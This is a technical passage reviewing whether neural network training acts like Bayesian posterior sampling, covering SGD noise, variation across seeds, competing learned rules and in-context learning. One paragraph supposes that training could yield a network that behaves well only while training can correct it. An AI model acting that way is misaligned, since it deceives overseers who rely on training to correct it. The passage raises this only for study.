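When several behaviours fit the data equally well, a posterior gives each a share of the probability. Repeated training runs can reproduce those shares only if something random spreads the runs over the different solutions. The two candidates are the random seed and SGD noise, which is the random difference between a minibatch gradient and the gradient of the population loss.

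Seed variation and SGD noise overlap because the seed also sets the order of the data, and therefore which examples share a batch. Researchers can still study them separately, because a larger batch reduces SGD noise, while a new seed gives a different sample of the noise without changing its amount.

### Batch size in one pass and in many

Vyas and colleagues varied the batch size for three networks: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic pictures from Nakkiran and colleagues; ConvNext-T on ImageNet photographs; and GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on C4 web text. They trained each network with one pass over plentiful data and, separately, with repeated passes over a small subset (50,000 pictures, 128,000 photographs or about 100 million tokens). ImageNet is too small for a true single pass, so they approximated one with ten passes over randomly altered photographs. They compared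 runs after equal numbers of steps, which separates the effect of noise from the extra computation that larger batches require.

With repeated data, the large-batch runs improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss than the small-batch runs. SGD noise therefore influenced which solution the network reached. In a single pass, small batches lost this advantage, and less noise gave a lower loss throughout. Small batches still did better on CIFAR-5m for a given number of examples, because they allowed more steps on the same examples.

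The main evidence for the posterior picture comes from classifiers that Mingard and colleagues trained on repeated data. Even if SGD noise helped select the functions those classifiers learned, it doesn't necessarily do so in single-epoch pretraining.

### The golden path hypothesis

Two explanations fit the single-pass result. Noisy runs might take a different route from noiseless gradient descent and end at worse solutions, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Or, under their golden path hypothesis, the runs might follow roughly the same route, with the noise adding some loss.

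To distinguish the two, they changed the batch size, and so the amount of noise, partway through training. One GPT-2 run used batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of its length, and then switched to batches of 512. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed a shifted copy of the loss curve from a run that had used 512 throughout. In another run, they cut the batch size from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, and the loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the curve for 64. If the noise from small batches had led the first run to a worse solution, its loss probably would not have recovered so quickly.

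Networks with equal loss can make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the networks' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one network gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the switch to large batches, the distance between the formerly noisy network and a low-noise network with the same loss matched the distance between two low-noise networks with different seeds. It had been larger before the switch. The result was the same on CIFAR-5m when all runs started from identical weights.

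This experiment compares the effect of extra noise with the distance between seeds, which isn't zero, so it shows only that the noise adds nothing lasting to the differences that already exist. It also averages over test data from the same source as the training data, so two groups of networks could pass this test and still behave differently on kinds of input that never occurred in training.

For a quadratic loss, the hypothesis is a theorem. With curvature h, learning rate η and noise ξ, one step is

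w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηξ.

The noise averages to zero, so the mean of many runs follows the noiseless path exactly, and the noise only raises the expected loss. This argument fails when the gradient isn't linear in w. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has two minima, at 1 and −1. From w = 0.1, noiseless descent ends at 1, but a noisy run can cross zero and end at −1.

Vyas and colleagues cite a toy problem where the hypothesis fails because noise lets SGD escape a sharp minimum in which gradient descent would stay. The hypothesis also fails when data is repeated. Its simplest form is false in weight space, since swapping two hidden neurons moves the weights a long way without changing the function.

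The deep linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues, in which noise slowed the learning of features without changing their order, show why it might have so little influence. If a two-layer network has learned an amount w of a feature with strength s, and the training labels themselves are noiseless, the variance that SGD noise adds to w at each moment is proportional to

(η/B) (s − w)² w²,

where B is the batch size. This is close to zero before the network starts learning the feature, largest when it has learned half, and zero again at the end. The noise is therefore weakest at the start, when a push could most easily decide which feature grows first.

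Without random errors in the labels, the theory predicts that every run ends at exactly w = s. If the labels contain random errors with variance σ², the final values of w form a narrow bell curve with variance of about (η/B)σ²s. For η = 0.01, B = 10, σ² = 0.1 and s = 1, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the runs scatter slightly around one solution. The amount of scatter depends on the learning rate and batch size, whereas the width of a posterior depends on the number of examples.

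Corlouer and colleagues leave open when the golden path hypothesis holds in general. They cite a proof that in another simple family, diagonal linear networks, SGD noise does favour sparser solutions. For language models, the direct evidence comes from a small GPT-2 trained for a few thousand steps. But its low-noise runs used about a million tokens per batch, and Olmo 3 7B used four million, so large pretraining runs probably have even less noise.

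### How far seeds drift apart

If SGD noise doesn't spread training runs over different solutions, any spread has to come from the seed. The most extensive public evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run started from new initial weights, used a new shuffle of the documents, and trained on about 300 billion tokens, at least 700 per parameter.

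The runs of each size had similar accuracy on standard tests, apart from two of the largest models, whose training loss spiked. Their answers to individual questions agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, possibly because all the models at first preferred the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four equally common options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Meanwhile each run agreed more and more with its own final answers, so the runs settled on different sets of answers.

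In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs per model size from the same collection, each with a different seed. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pair of runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
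|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Predictions are still close to uniform |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | First use of context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Fuller use of context, including repeated patterns |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models became both more accurate and less alike. The smallest models never reconverged, and ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the final models disagreed more than untrained ones.

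A textbook posterior would leave much less disagreement. With d well-determined parameters and n examples, two independent draws have an expected divergence of about d/n, which is at most 0.0015 nats for these models. In Fehlauer and colleagues' ranking, the divergence ran from about 0.01 for the most settled tokens to 2.9 for the least, with a middle value of about 0.41, more than 250 times the textbook figure.

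The runs could still be posterior draws if the posterior contained many separate solutions with nearly equal loss. But the size of the disagreement counts against this. If two networks give the possible tokens probabilities p and q, averaging their logits lowers the loss, relative to the mean of the two, by

−log Σ √(p q),

whichever token comes next. For moderate disagreement this is about a quarter of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.41 implies a gain of about 0.1 nats. If a single network of the same size could represent the average, its loss would be lower than the average of the two, and over hundreds of billions of tokens the posterior would overwhelmingly prefer it. Kim and colleagues found that one network could reproduce most of an ensemble's gain, though with far less text per parameter. The small Pythia models may simply lack the capacity.

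Training runs with different seeds give more similar results where the training text gives clear guidance. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap was at most 0.160 in 90% of cases.

Differences in test scores between runs can also overstate how much the models differ, because a finite test set adds variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated figure for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the finite test set.

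### Equal loss, different rules

Larger differences appear on inputs that the training data never cover. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, an early demonstration, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on pairs that differ only in who did what to whom, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some of the models apparently treated any two sentences with the same words as equivalent.

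All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models with the word-matching shortcut and those without it lie in separate basins of the loss. The shortcut is therefore a distinct solution that only some runs reach.

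Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024, *Sometimes I am a Tree*) studied a cleaner case, in which small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "The cat has eaten the fish that can swim", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary to the front gives the right question. For "The cat that can swim has eaten", only moving the main auxiliary works. The training questions all came from statements of the first kind, so they fitted both rules. The models also learned to copy statements, and these could include ones with a clause in the middle.

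All 50 seeds scored 100% on new ambiguous questions, whatever sentences the copying task contained. No seed learned the correct rule when none of the copied sentences had mid-sentence clauses, but most did when all of them had such clauses. When only some had them, stable runs ended close to either 0% or 100% on the unambiguous questions, while other runs kept switching between the rules even though their training loss was steady.

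The outcome also depended on how many sentence structures the copying task included. With fewer than five, the networks memorised them and adopted neither rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with about 50 or more, most runs settled on one rule.

The switching runs look a little like a sampler moving between two good solutions. But a sampler that had run long enough would split its time between the two rules in the same proportions whatever the seed, while Qin and colleagues' committed runs each stayed with one rule.

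Zhao, Qin and colleagues found such two-peaked outcomes in several other settings in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers from 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. On the question task with 80 seeds, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, as if they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

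In a test closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training from 80 seeds. The training data was 10% multiple-choice questions and the rest was news text. Some runs learned to answer in the required format and scored at least 25%, the level of guessing, while others stayed near zero. Across the same seeds, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the questions instead of accuracy. With more than 20% questions, or with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored roughly at or above the level of guessing.

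These experiments show that training runs with similar losses can behave very differently, and that their behaviours can cluster. They don't reproduce pretraining, however. Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 72 words and a small repeated dataset, and the Qwen runs made two to five passes over their data.

### When the data cannot decide

Suppose two models A and B, such as the two rules for forming questions, give the data the same probability. Their posterior odds then equal their prior odds, however large n is. If A has nine times the prior probability of B, about nine-tenths of the posterior draws that follow either rule should follow A.

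The odds between whole regions of weight space can still change with the amount of data. If the networks that follow A have a learning coefficient lower by 2, ten times as much data multiplies their odds by about 100, because more data rules out weight settings that only nearly fit. This effect still comes from the prior, since it depends on how the prior's volume is arranged around the best fit.

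Exact ties between rules are probably rare in web text. Even if the prior favoured the wrong question rule by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, ten questions would cancel that preference if the wrong rule's log-likelihood were 10 nats lower than the right rule's on each. Real underdetermined behaviour must therefore involve situations that the text hardly covers.

The rival account is that a network keeps whichever solution it learns first. Once that solution explains the data, little error remains to teach the network another. The two-layer equation used by Corlouer and colleagues can be adapted to show this. Suppose two cues always occur together in training, and the network has to output 1 from w₁ + 2w₂, where the second cue is twice as strong. With e = 1 − w₁ − 2w₂ as the remaining error,

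dw₁/dt = 2e w₁ and dw₂/dt = 4e w₂.

If both weights start at 0.001, the stronger cue ends up supplying 98% of the output. If w₁ starts at 0.1 instead, the weaker cue supplies 85%. Both networks reach zero loss, and their outputs differ only when one cue appears without the other. A posterior depends on the prior probability of each combination of weights, not on where the weights started in training.

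The two accounts sometimes agree. In a one-layer linear network with noiseless data and no weight decay, if the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian prior, the final weights are distributed exactly as the posterior, because training doesn't change the parts of the weights that the data don't determine. In deeper networks, the accounts make different predictions.

| Change | Posterior picture | First solution learned |
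|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | Each solution appears in proportion to its posterior share | Nearly all runs agree if one solution is much faster to learn, and split if the speeds are close |
| Examples that favour B moved to the start, same total data | Shares stay the same | B becomes more common |
| Different learning rate or optimizer | Shares stay the same | Shares can change |

Both accounts can explain the two-peaked outcomes and the effect of the copying task, so neither result shows which is right. Under the posterior picture, the copying task would have its effect because networks able to copy mid-sentence clauses mostly occupy regions where the correct question rule is common. Under the rival account, it would have its effect because networks learn sentence structure for copying and then reuse it.

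Other evidence counts against each account in its simplest form. Late batches influence trained models more than early ones do, which is hard to reconcile with a posterior that ignores order, although this evidence concerns how well models retain particular texts, not which rule they learn. Qin and colleagues cite evidence against the rival account from earlier work by Murty and colleagues. Transformers in that work first used the wrong question rule and switched to the correct one long after their ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. What a network learns first can therefore be replaced later, even without obvious pressure from the loss.

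The difference would matter for learned goals, for example. A training run might produce a network that behaves well only while training can correct it. Under the posterior picture, the share of runs that do so depends on the prior weight of such networks. Under the rival account, the result of a run depends on whether the network learns the intended goal before it learns enough about its training to act on another one. A developer could then influence the result by changing the order of the training data.

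### Why no direct test exists

Repeating Mingard and colleagues' comparison on language models would require the posterior probability of each solution, which nobody can reliably calculate for large networks.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt at a global sample. They sampled the weights of small image and film-review classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as a particle rolling over the loss surface with occasional random pushes. To check the result, they ran several chains and compared the variation between chains with the variation within each. The ratio, called R̂, is close to 1 when the chains explore the same region. For predicted probabilities, it was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, but for some individual weights it was very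 large.

One critic objects that the chains may therefore not have sampled the posterior. Chains that jump quickly between regions can agree in their predictions and still spend too little time in the largest regions, where solutions are expected to generalize best. This could explain why the sampled networks did worse than ordinarily trained ones in some tests. Agreement between predictions doesn't rule out the objection, but the weight-space figures don't prove it either, since chains that settle into copies of the same solution with neurons swapped would also have a high R̂.

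Samplers that need less compute lack convergence guarantees for deep networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence proofs for Langevin methods assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. In a deep linear network with M layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the gradient grows too fast for those proofs. For example, with the loss w⁴ and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from w = 1 moves to 0.6, but from w = 3 it jumps to −7.8 and then to 182. A sampler adds random noise at every step, so it can eventually land where the updates diverge.

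Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore propose sampling only near a trained network. They add a penalty that keeps the weights close to their trained values, and estimate the learning coefficient from the average rise in loss. This works in deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters, but it describes only the region around one solution. It doesn't measure how many other regions contain networks with the same behaviour, or how much prior probability those regions have in total. The odds between two behaviours depend on the total for each.

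Researchers could test the posterior picture indirectly, without sampling, by training two groups of networks on the same ambiguous dataset and placing the examples that favour one rule early for one group and late for the other. The posterior picture predicts the same split between rules in both groups. With 80 runs in each, as many as Zhao and colleagues used, a difference of about 22 percentage points would usually be detectable. Van der Wal and colleagues released three 160-million-parameter models that differ only in their data order and three that differ only in their initial weights, which are too few to measure such a split. Repeated runs with different seeds are also scarce at larger scales. The largest collection they mention is ten models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, and its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

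## Posteriors over strategies and over contexts

Researchers cannot compute the posterior over a large network's weights, but they can test Bayesian formulas where they can write down every possibility and its probability. In some experiments the possibilities are strategies a network could use to predict its training data, and in others they are sources that could have produced the text in the prompt. Both kinds of experiment study in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to examples in its input without changing its weights.

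### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of D tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn that holds several types of ball in fixed proportions. Before training, they drew the proportions of D urns at random. For every training sequence, they picked one of these urns and drew new balls from it, so the urns recurred but the sequences were new. A single pass over web text is similar because the same kinds of source keep producing new text. The other two settings were linear regression, where each task is a set of regression weights, and classifying noisy items.

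A network can predict such sequences in two ways, both Bayesian. The memorizing predictor stores the D training urns, computes how probable each one is given the balls drawn so far, and averages their proportions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalizing predictor ignores the training urns and treats all possible proportions of balls as equally probable before any are drawn. This is equivalent to counting the balls of each type drawn so far, adding one to each count, and predicting each type in proportion to the result.

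Suppose the training set contains only two urns, used equally often, which emit A with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, like the two letter models. After a new sequence begins with five Bs, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn and gives A a probability of 0.50, while the generalizing predictor gives it 1/7, or about 0.14. The memorizing predictor is right if the sequence comes from a training urn, but the generalizing predictor does much better if it comes from an unfamiliar urn that rarely emits A.

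The memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower loss on sequences from the training tasks, but the transformers often behaved like the generalizing predictor. With few training tasks they soon memorized, and with many they were still generalizing at the end of training, which usually lasted 100,000 steps. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first and later switched to memorizing, which made their predictions for new tasks worse.

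### The odds between two strategies

To explain these changes, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors as competing hypotheses about the training data. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here ΔL is the amount by which M's average loss is lower than G's, and ΔK^β is the penalty for M's greater complexity. The formula for the network's predictions is then a weighted average,

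σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G, where σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

Early in training, the complexity term is larger than the loss term, so the simpler predictor G dominates. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the complexity term and M comes to dominate. With more tasks, M has to store more, so its complexity term is larger and the switch from G to M comes later.

The complexity of a predictor is, in principle, the length of the shortest program that computes it, which nobody can calculate. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compressed each predictor's code and the data it needs, such as the table of urns, with each of four file compressors and used the smallest file size. The exponent β converts this size into a penalty for a particular transformer.

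That leaves α, β and γ as the only adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them separately for each of 72 configurations, which differed in task type, task dimension, sequence length and network width. Each configuration comprised 11 training runs, with D between 4 and 4,096. They used 80% of the combinations of D and N for fitting and kept the rest for checking. In linear regression, the formula matched the transformers' predictions with a mean R² of 0.97. The mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task. The calculated probability of M also correlated at 0.98 or more with a separate measure of how close each transformer was to M relative to G.

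Only three numbers per configuration describe whole training runs, which is strong evidence that loss and complexity trade off in roughly this way. The value of β also fell exponentially as network width increased, so wider networks learned complex strategies more readily and memorized sooner.

### Why the evidence has to be discounted

In an ordinary Bayesian comparison of two fixed predictors, α would be zero, because each new sequence would add the same expected amount to the log odds. The fitted formula raises N to the power 1 − α, so if α were 0.5, a hundred times as many steps would supply only ten times the evidence.

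The discount has a large effect on when the network switches. Setting η to zero gives the switching time

N\* = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the ratio in the brackets is 1,000. With α = 0, the switch comes after 1,000 steps, and doubling the complexity term delays it to 2,000. With α = 0.5, the switch comes after a million steps, and doubling the complexity term delays it to four million. Adding tasks usually also brings the two predictors closer together. If adding tasks halved ΔL as well as doubling the complexity term, the switch at α = 0.5 would come 16 times later instead of four.

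The measured switching times did rise more than proportionally with the number of urns. To look for a switch, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The last two switches they observed did not match the prediction, because training moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula implies. When they set α to zero, the formula predicted memorization far too early, so it fits only if later evidence counts for less than earlier evidence.

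The tempered posteriors considered earlier for unfinished runs also discount the evidence, but by a constant factor. This would change γ but leave α at zero, so doubling the complexity would still only double the switching time. Explaining the strategy experiments requires a discount that grows as training continues.

Wurgaft and colleagues derive the discount from the power law by which a network's loss falls during training, but their argument is loose. They describe a sum as the loss that training has removed, but they add up the excess loss that remains at each step. By that measure, a network that learned more slowly would have received more evidence. They also estimate α from the transformers' predictions, not from the loss curves, so its value can reflect any other difference between gradient descent and Bayesian updating. The stronger evidence for the discount is that the formula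 fails without it.

One plausible reason for the failure is that a Bayesian has both predictors from the start and only has to choose between them, while a transformer first has to build the memorizing predictor by learning the details of every task through many small updates. Some of the delay that the formula attributes to weak evidence may be the time this learning takes.

### The same trade-off from singular learning theory

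A group that includes Daniel Murfet reached a similar formula by another route. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same early generalization and later memorization in linear regression, and explained them with singular learning theory. In the free-energy formula, complexity is measured by the learning coefficient, so the log odds after n examples would be approximately

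nΔL − Δλ log n.

The loss term again eventually overtakes the complexity term. But this is an ordinary posterior with no discount, and its switching time grows only slightly faster than the complexity. If Δλ is 1,000 times ΔL, the switch comes after about 9,100 examples. Doubling Δλ delays it to about 19,800 examples, 2.2 times as many.

The learning coefficient depends on how a particular architecture implements a strategy, which compressed file size doesn't take into account. However, Carroll and colleagues couldn't estimate the coefficient for the two idealized predictors, so their analysis is only qualitative, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out. Compressed file size is a crude measure, but it is easy to calculate and made quantitative predictions possible.

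### How far the strategy account reaches

The file sizes need a lot of adjustment. Suppose M compresses to 10,000 bits and G to 2,000. With β = 1, the prior would favour G by 5,500 nats. With β = 0.5, it would favour G by only 38. The compressed sizes therefore do little more than rank the strategies, while the fit determines the strength of the preference for simplicity. In three of the classification configurations, even the ranking was wrong. The two programs had nearly the same compressed size, although the transformers clearly memorized a few items more easily than they learned to copy a label from the context. In these cases, the researchers multiplied the size of G by five to make the formula work.

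The transformers were also tiny, with 64-dimensional internal states. The tasks had two dominant strategies that the researchers could write down in advance, and nobody has a comparable list for predicting web text. The formula doesn't apply at the beginning of training, when a network follows neither of the two strategies.

The results depended on training settings in ways that a posterior wouldn't. At a constant learning rate, some runs stopped moving towards M before they reached it, although M had the lower loss. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes brought the runs closer to the Bayesian trajectory. In linear regression, it helped after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000.

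This posterior also differs in kind from one over weights. A posterior probability of 0.3 for M normally means that 30% of sampled networks would be memorizing networks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, it means that every network's predictions are a model average, weighted 30% to M and 70% to G. The formula does not give the fraction of seeds that would end in each strategy.

Their derivation does begin with a posterior over weights. It adds up the prior probability of all weight settings that compute M, does the same for G, and then replaces these totals with the complexity penalties. But a network whose predictions blend 30% of one with 70% of the other computes neither M nor G, so neither total includes it. As with the colour and shape rules of Marty and colleagues, the good fit supports a preference for simplicity but doesn't show that the preference comes from the volume of weight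 space.

### Inference about the source of a text

The memorizing and generalizing predictors are themselves Bayesian. Each infers a task from the balls or numbers in the current sequence. This inference follows from the training objective and would appear even if training were unrelated to a posterior.

Suppose 90% of the documents in a training set come from the fair letter source and 10% from the tilted one. Among all documents that begin with A, A, A, A, B, the next letter is A 57% of the time, which is the Bayesian model average from the original example. A network therefore minimizes its expected loss by giving A that probability. It needs no explicit instruction to apply Bayes' rule, because the correct frequencies already reflect how probable each source is given the first five letters. In general, if θ is the unknown source and c the context, the prediction with the lowest expected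 loss is

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c) dθ.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this to explain why language models can learn from examples in a prompt. A biography tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To continue such a document well, a model has to recognize what kind of document it is. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then names Marie Curie, the same ability leads the model to infer the shared pattern and answer that she was Polish.

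A prompt of this kind is an unlikely document, since biographies don't jump from one person to the next. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed. In their model, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between unseen states and emits tokens that depend on the current state. As the number of examples grows, the most probable prediction becomes the correct one, provided each example carries more information about the pattern than the unnatural transitions between examples destroy. The proof assumes that the language model matches the distribution of its training text exactly, so it describes what a perfectly trained network would do with a prompt and doesn't model the training process.

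The word "posterior" has now referred to three different things.

| Posterior over | Where the prior comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Usually the random initialization | The training set |
| Strategies | The complexity of each strategy | The training set, discounted |
| Sources of the current text | How often each source occurs in the training set | The text in the prompt |

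### Tasks with a known answer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested whether real networks reach this ideal. They used "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. After a network has seen k pairs, the 20 − k unused symbols are equally probable answers for the next input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so the network can't memorize them.

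A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. In a second task, tracking a five-state hidden Markov model, its average error was below 0.0001 bits. The error rose only to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, which suggests that the network had learned a general updating procedure. Five seeds produced nearly identical error curves for this task, as one would expect when the data determine the answer, whatever distribution the weights come from.

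The training loss defines the Bayesian answer, but a network reaches it only if its architecture can carry out the necessary calculation and gradient descent finds a way to do so. On the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues found average errors of about 0.4 bits for both LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and a plain feedforward network of similar size, although the LSTMs had done almost as well as transformers on the mapping task.

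*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the task harder by adding uncertainty about the type of rule. Each sequence is equally likely to follow a rotation, which adds a fixed number to each of 16 symbols and wraps around at the end, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first pair fixes the size of the rotation, so a rotation predicts the second output with certainty, while an arbitrary mapping gives it a probability of 1/15. Two pairs that fit a rotation therefore raise the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.995.

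A small transformer learned to make this inference when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. It failed, with an average error of 1.28 bits, when the researchers relabelled the symbols differently in each sequence and gave the new order at the start. An exact Bayesian would be unaffected, because both versions contain the same information. Enlarging the network 112-fold, to 316 million parameters, didn't help. A relabelling that stayed the same throughout training caused no difficulty, and neither did rules that require no arithmetic, such as mappings that return to the starting symbol when applied twice. Transformers can thus carry out exact Bayesian inference in some tasks but fail to do so in others where Bayes' rule is equally easy to apply.

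### When the training tasks are few

In the wind tunnels, every sequence came from a new task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead trained transformers on a limited set of regression tasks and compared them with the two Bayesian predictors. The transformers matched the memorizing predictor with up to about 64 tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards the generalizing predictor, here ridge regression. More training sequences from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it.

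Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because the memorizing predictor is the Bayesian answer for the tasks that occurred in training. The network had a higher training loss than that predictor but did much better on new tasks. The standard run used 128 million sequences, or about 4,000 for each of 32,768 tasks, so lack of data is not an obvious explanation.

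Wurgaft and colleagues dispute both the label and the threshold. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior covers all possible tasks, and learning it can be the rational choice for a learner biased toward simple strategies. They also found that networks that seemed to have settled on generalizing kept getting closer to both predictors, and approached the memorizing one faster, so they might still switch given enough time. But their clearest examples had 256 and 512 tasks in a smaller network, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported for their standard model. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also allows the switch to come arbitrarily late as the two predictors become more alike, and no practical experiment could distinguish a very late switch from a permanent threshold.

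### Tests on pretrained language models

Nobody knows the exact posterior over sources for a model trained on web text. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) therefore tested the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have whenever the order of the observations is irrelevant. If a model samples further observations from its own predictions, those samples contain no new information, so its average prediction shouldn't change.

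The counting rule has this property. After A, A, A, A, B, it gives A a probability of 5/7. If the invented sixth letter is A, this rises to 6/8, and if it is B, it falls to 5/8. The average is 5/7 × 6/8 + 2/7 × 5/8, which is 5/7 again. A model that overreacted to its own letter, moving to 0.80 after an A or 0.60 after a B, would average about 0.74, so it would become more confident in A on average without seeing any new evidence.

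Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4, the results of 50 biased coin flips and had them continue the series. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but drifted more often when they generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with fictional patients described in words. Some models' uncertainty shrank more slowly with new data than it should have.

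Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is correct for data whose order doesn't matter, but it doesn't rule out Bayesian inference over the sources of web text. Real documents change topic, contain copying errors and end. A model that allows for this could reasonably change its predictions as a list of coin flips grows. Falck and colleagues recognize part of the problem and kept the synthetic sequences short because small departures accumulate. They also suggest that later training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin flips.

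All of those models are now several generations old. Dalal and colleagues tested more recent frontier models on their rule-selection tasks and found that the models' predictions shifted in the right direction, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of a small transformer trained for the purpose. The figure is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens or a few samples from each model.

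### A prior made entirely of artificial languages

Researchers can also give a network a particular prior over contexts by choosing the sources in its training data. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer entirely on artificial byte sequences. Each sequence was the output of a new random program, a small network of variables that influence each other over time. The transformer saw 150 billion bytes in total, and each sequence only once.

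With its weights fixed, it could still learn to predict real languages from context. On Wikipedia articles in six languages, its loss began at 8 bits per byte, the value for random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. It also predicted source code, proteins, music and speech better than standard compression programs. For source code, it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for the best of those programs. It never improved on chance for the binary digits of π.

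The training objective and the steady improvement both fit the idea that the network infers which program could have produced the text. But file compressors are a much weaker standard than the exact posteriors in the wind tunnels. An exact calculation would require averaging over all the random programs and their hidden states, which isn't feasible, so it's unknown how close the network comes to the exact result.

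The experiment clearly separates the two priors. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich put a prior over languages into the network through their choice of training data, not through the distribution of initial weights.

### What in-context inference reveals about training

In the letter example, if the training set contained equal numbers of documents from the two sources instead of a 90–10 split, the best prediction after A, A, A, A, B would be 0.72 instead of 0.57. Changing the distribution of initial weights would not change the best prediction. Any training method that got close to the minimum loss would produce a network with the same in-context posterior, whether or not it sampled from a posterior over weights. Agarwal and colleagues state that they make no claim about a posterior over weights.

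In-context behaviour is more informative about training when the loss doesn't determine that behaviour, or when the network misses the optimum. Xie and colleagues found that larger networks learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory based only on the distribution of the text can't explain. Raventós and colleagues found that networks generalized with fewer pretraining tasks when weight decay was stronger, and needed more tasks when they were deeper or wider. The data favoured the memorizing predictor in every case, so these differences must come from the architecture and the training method. They could reflect a prior that favours simple functions, or networks could be learning simple strategies first and replacing them slowly.

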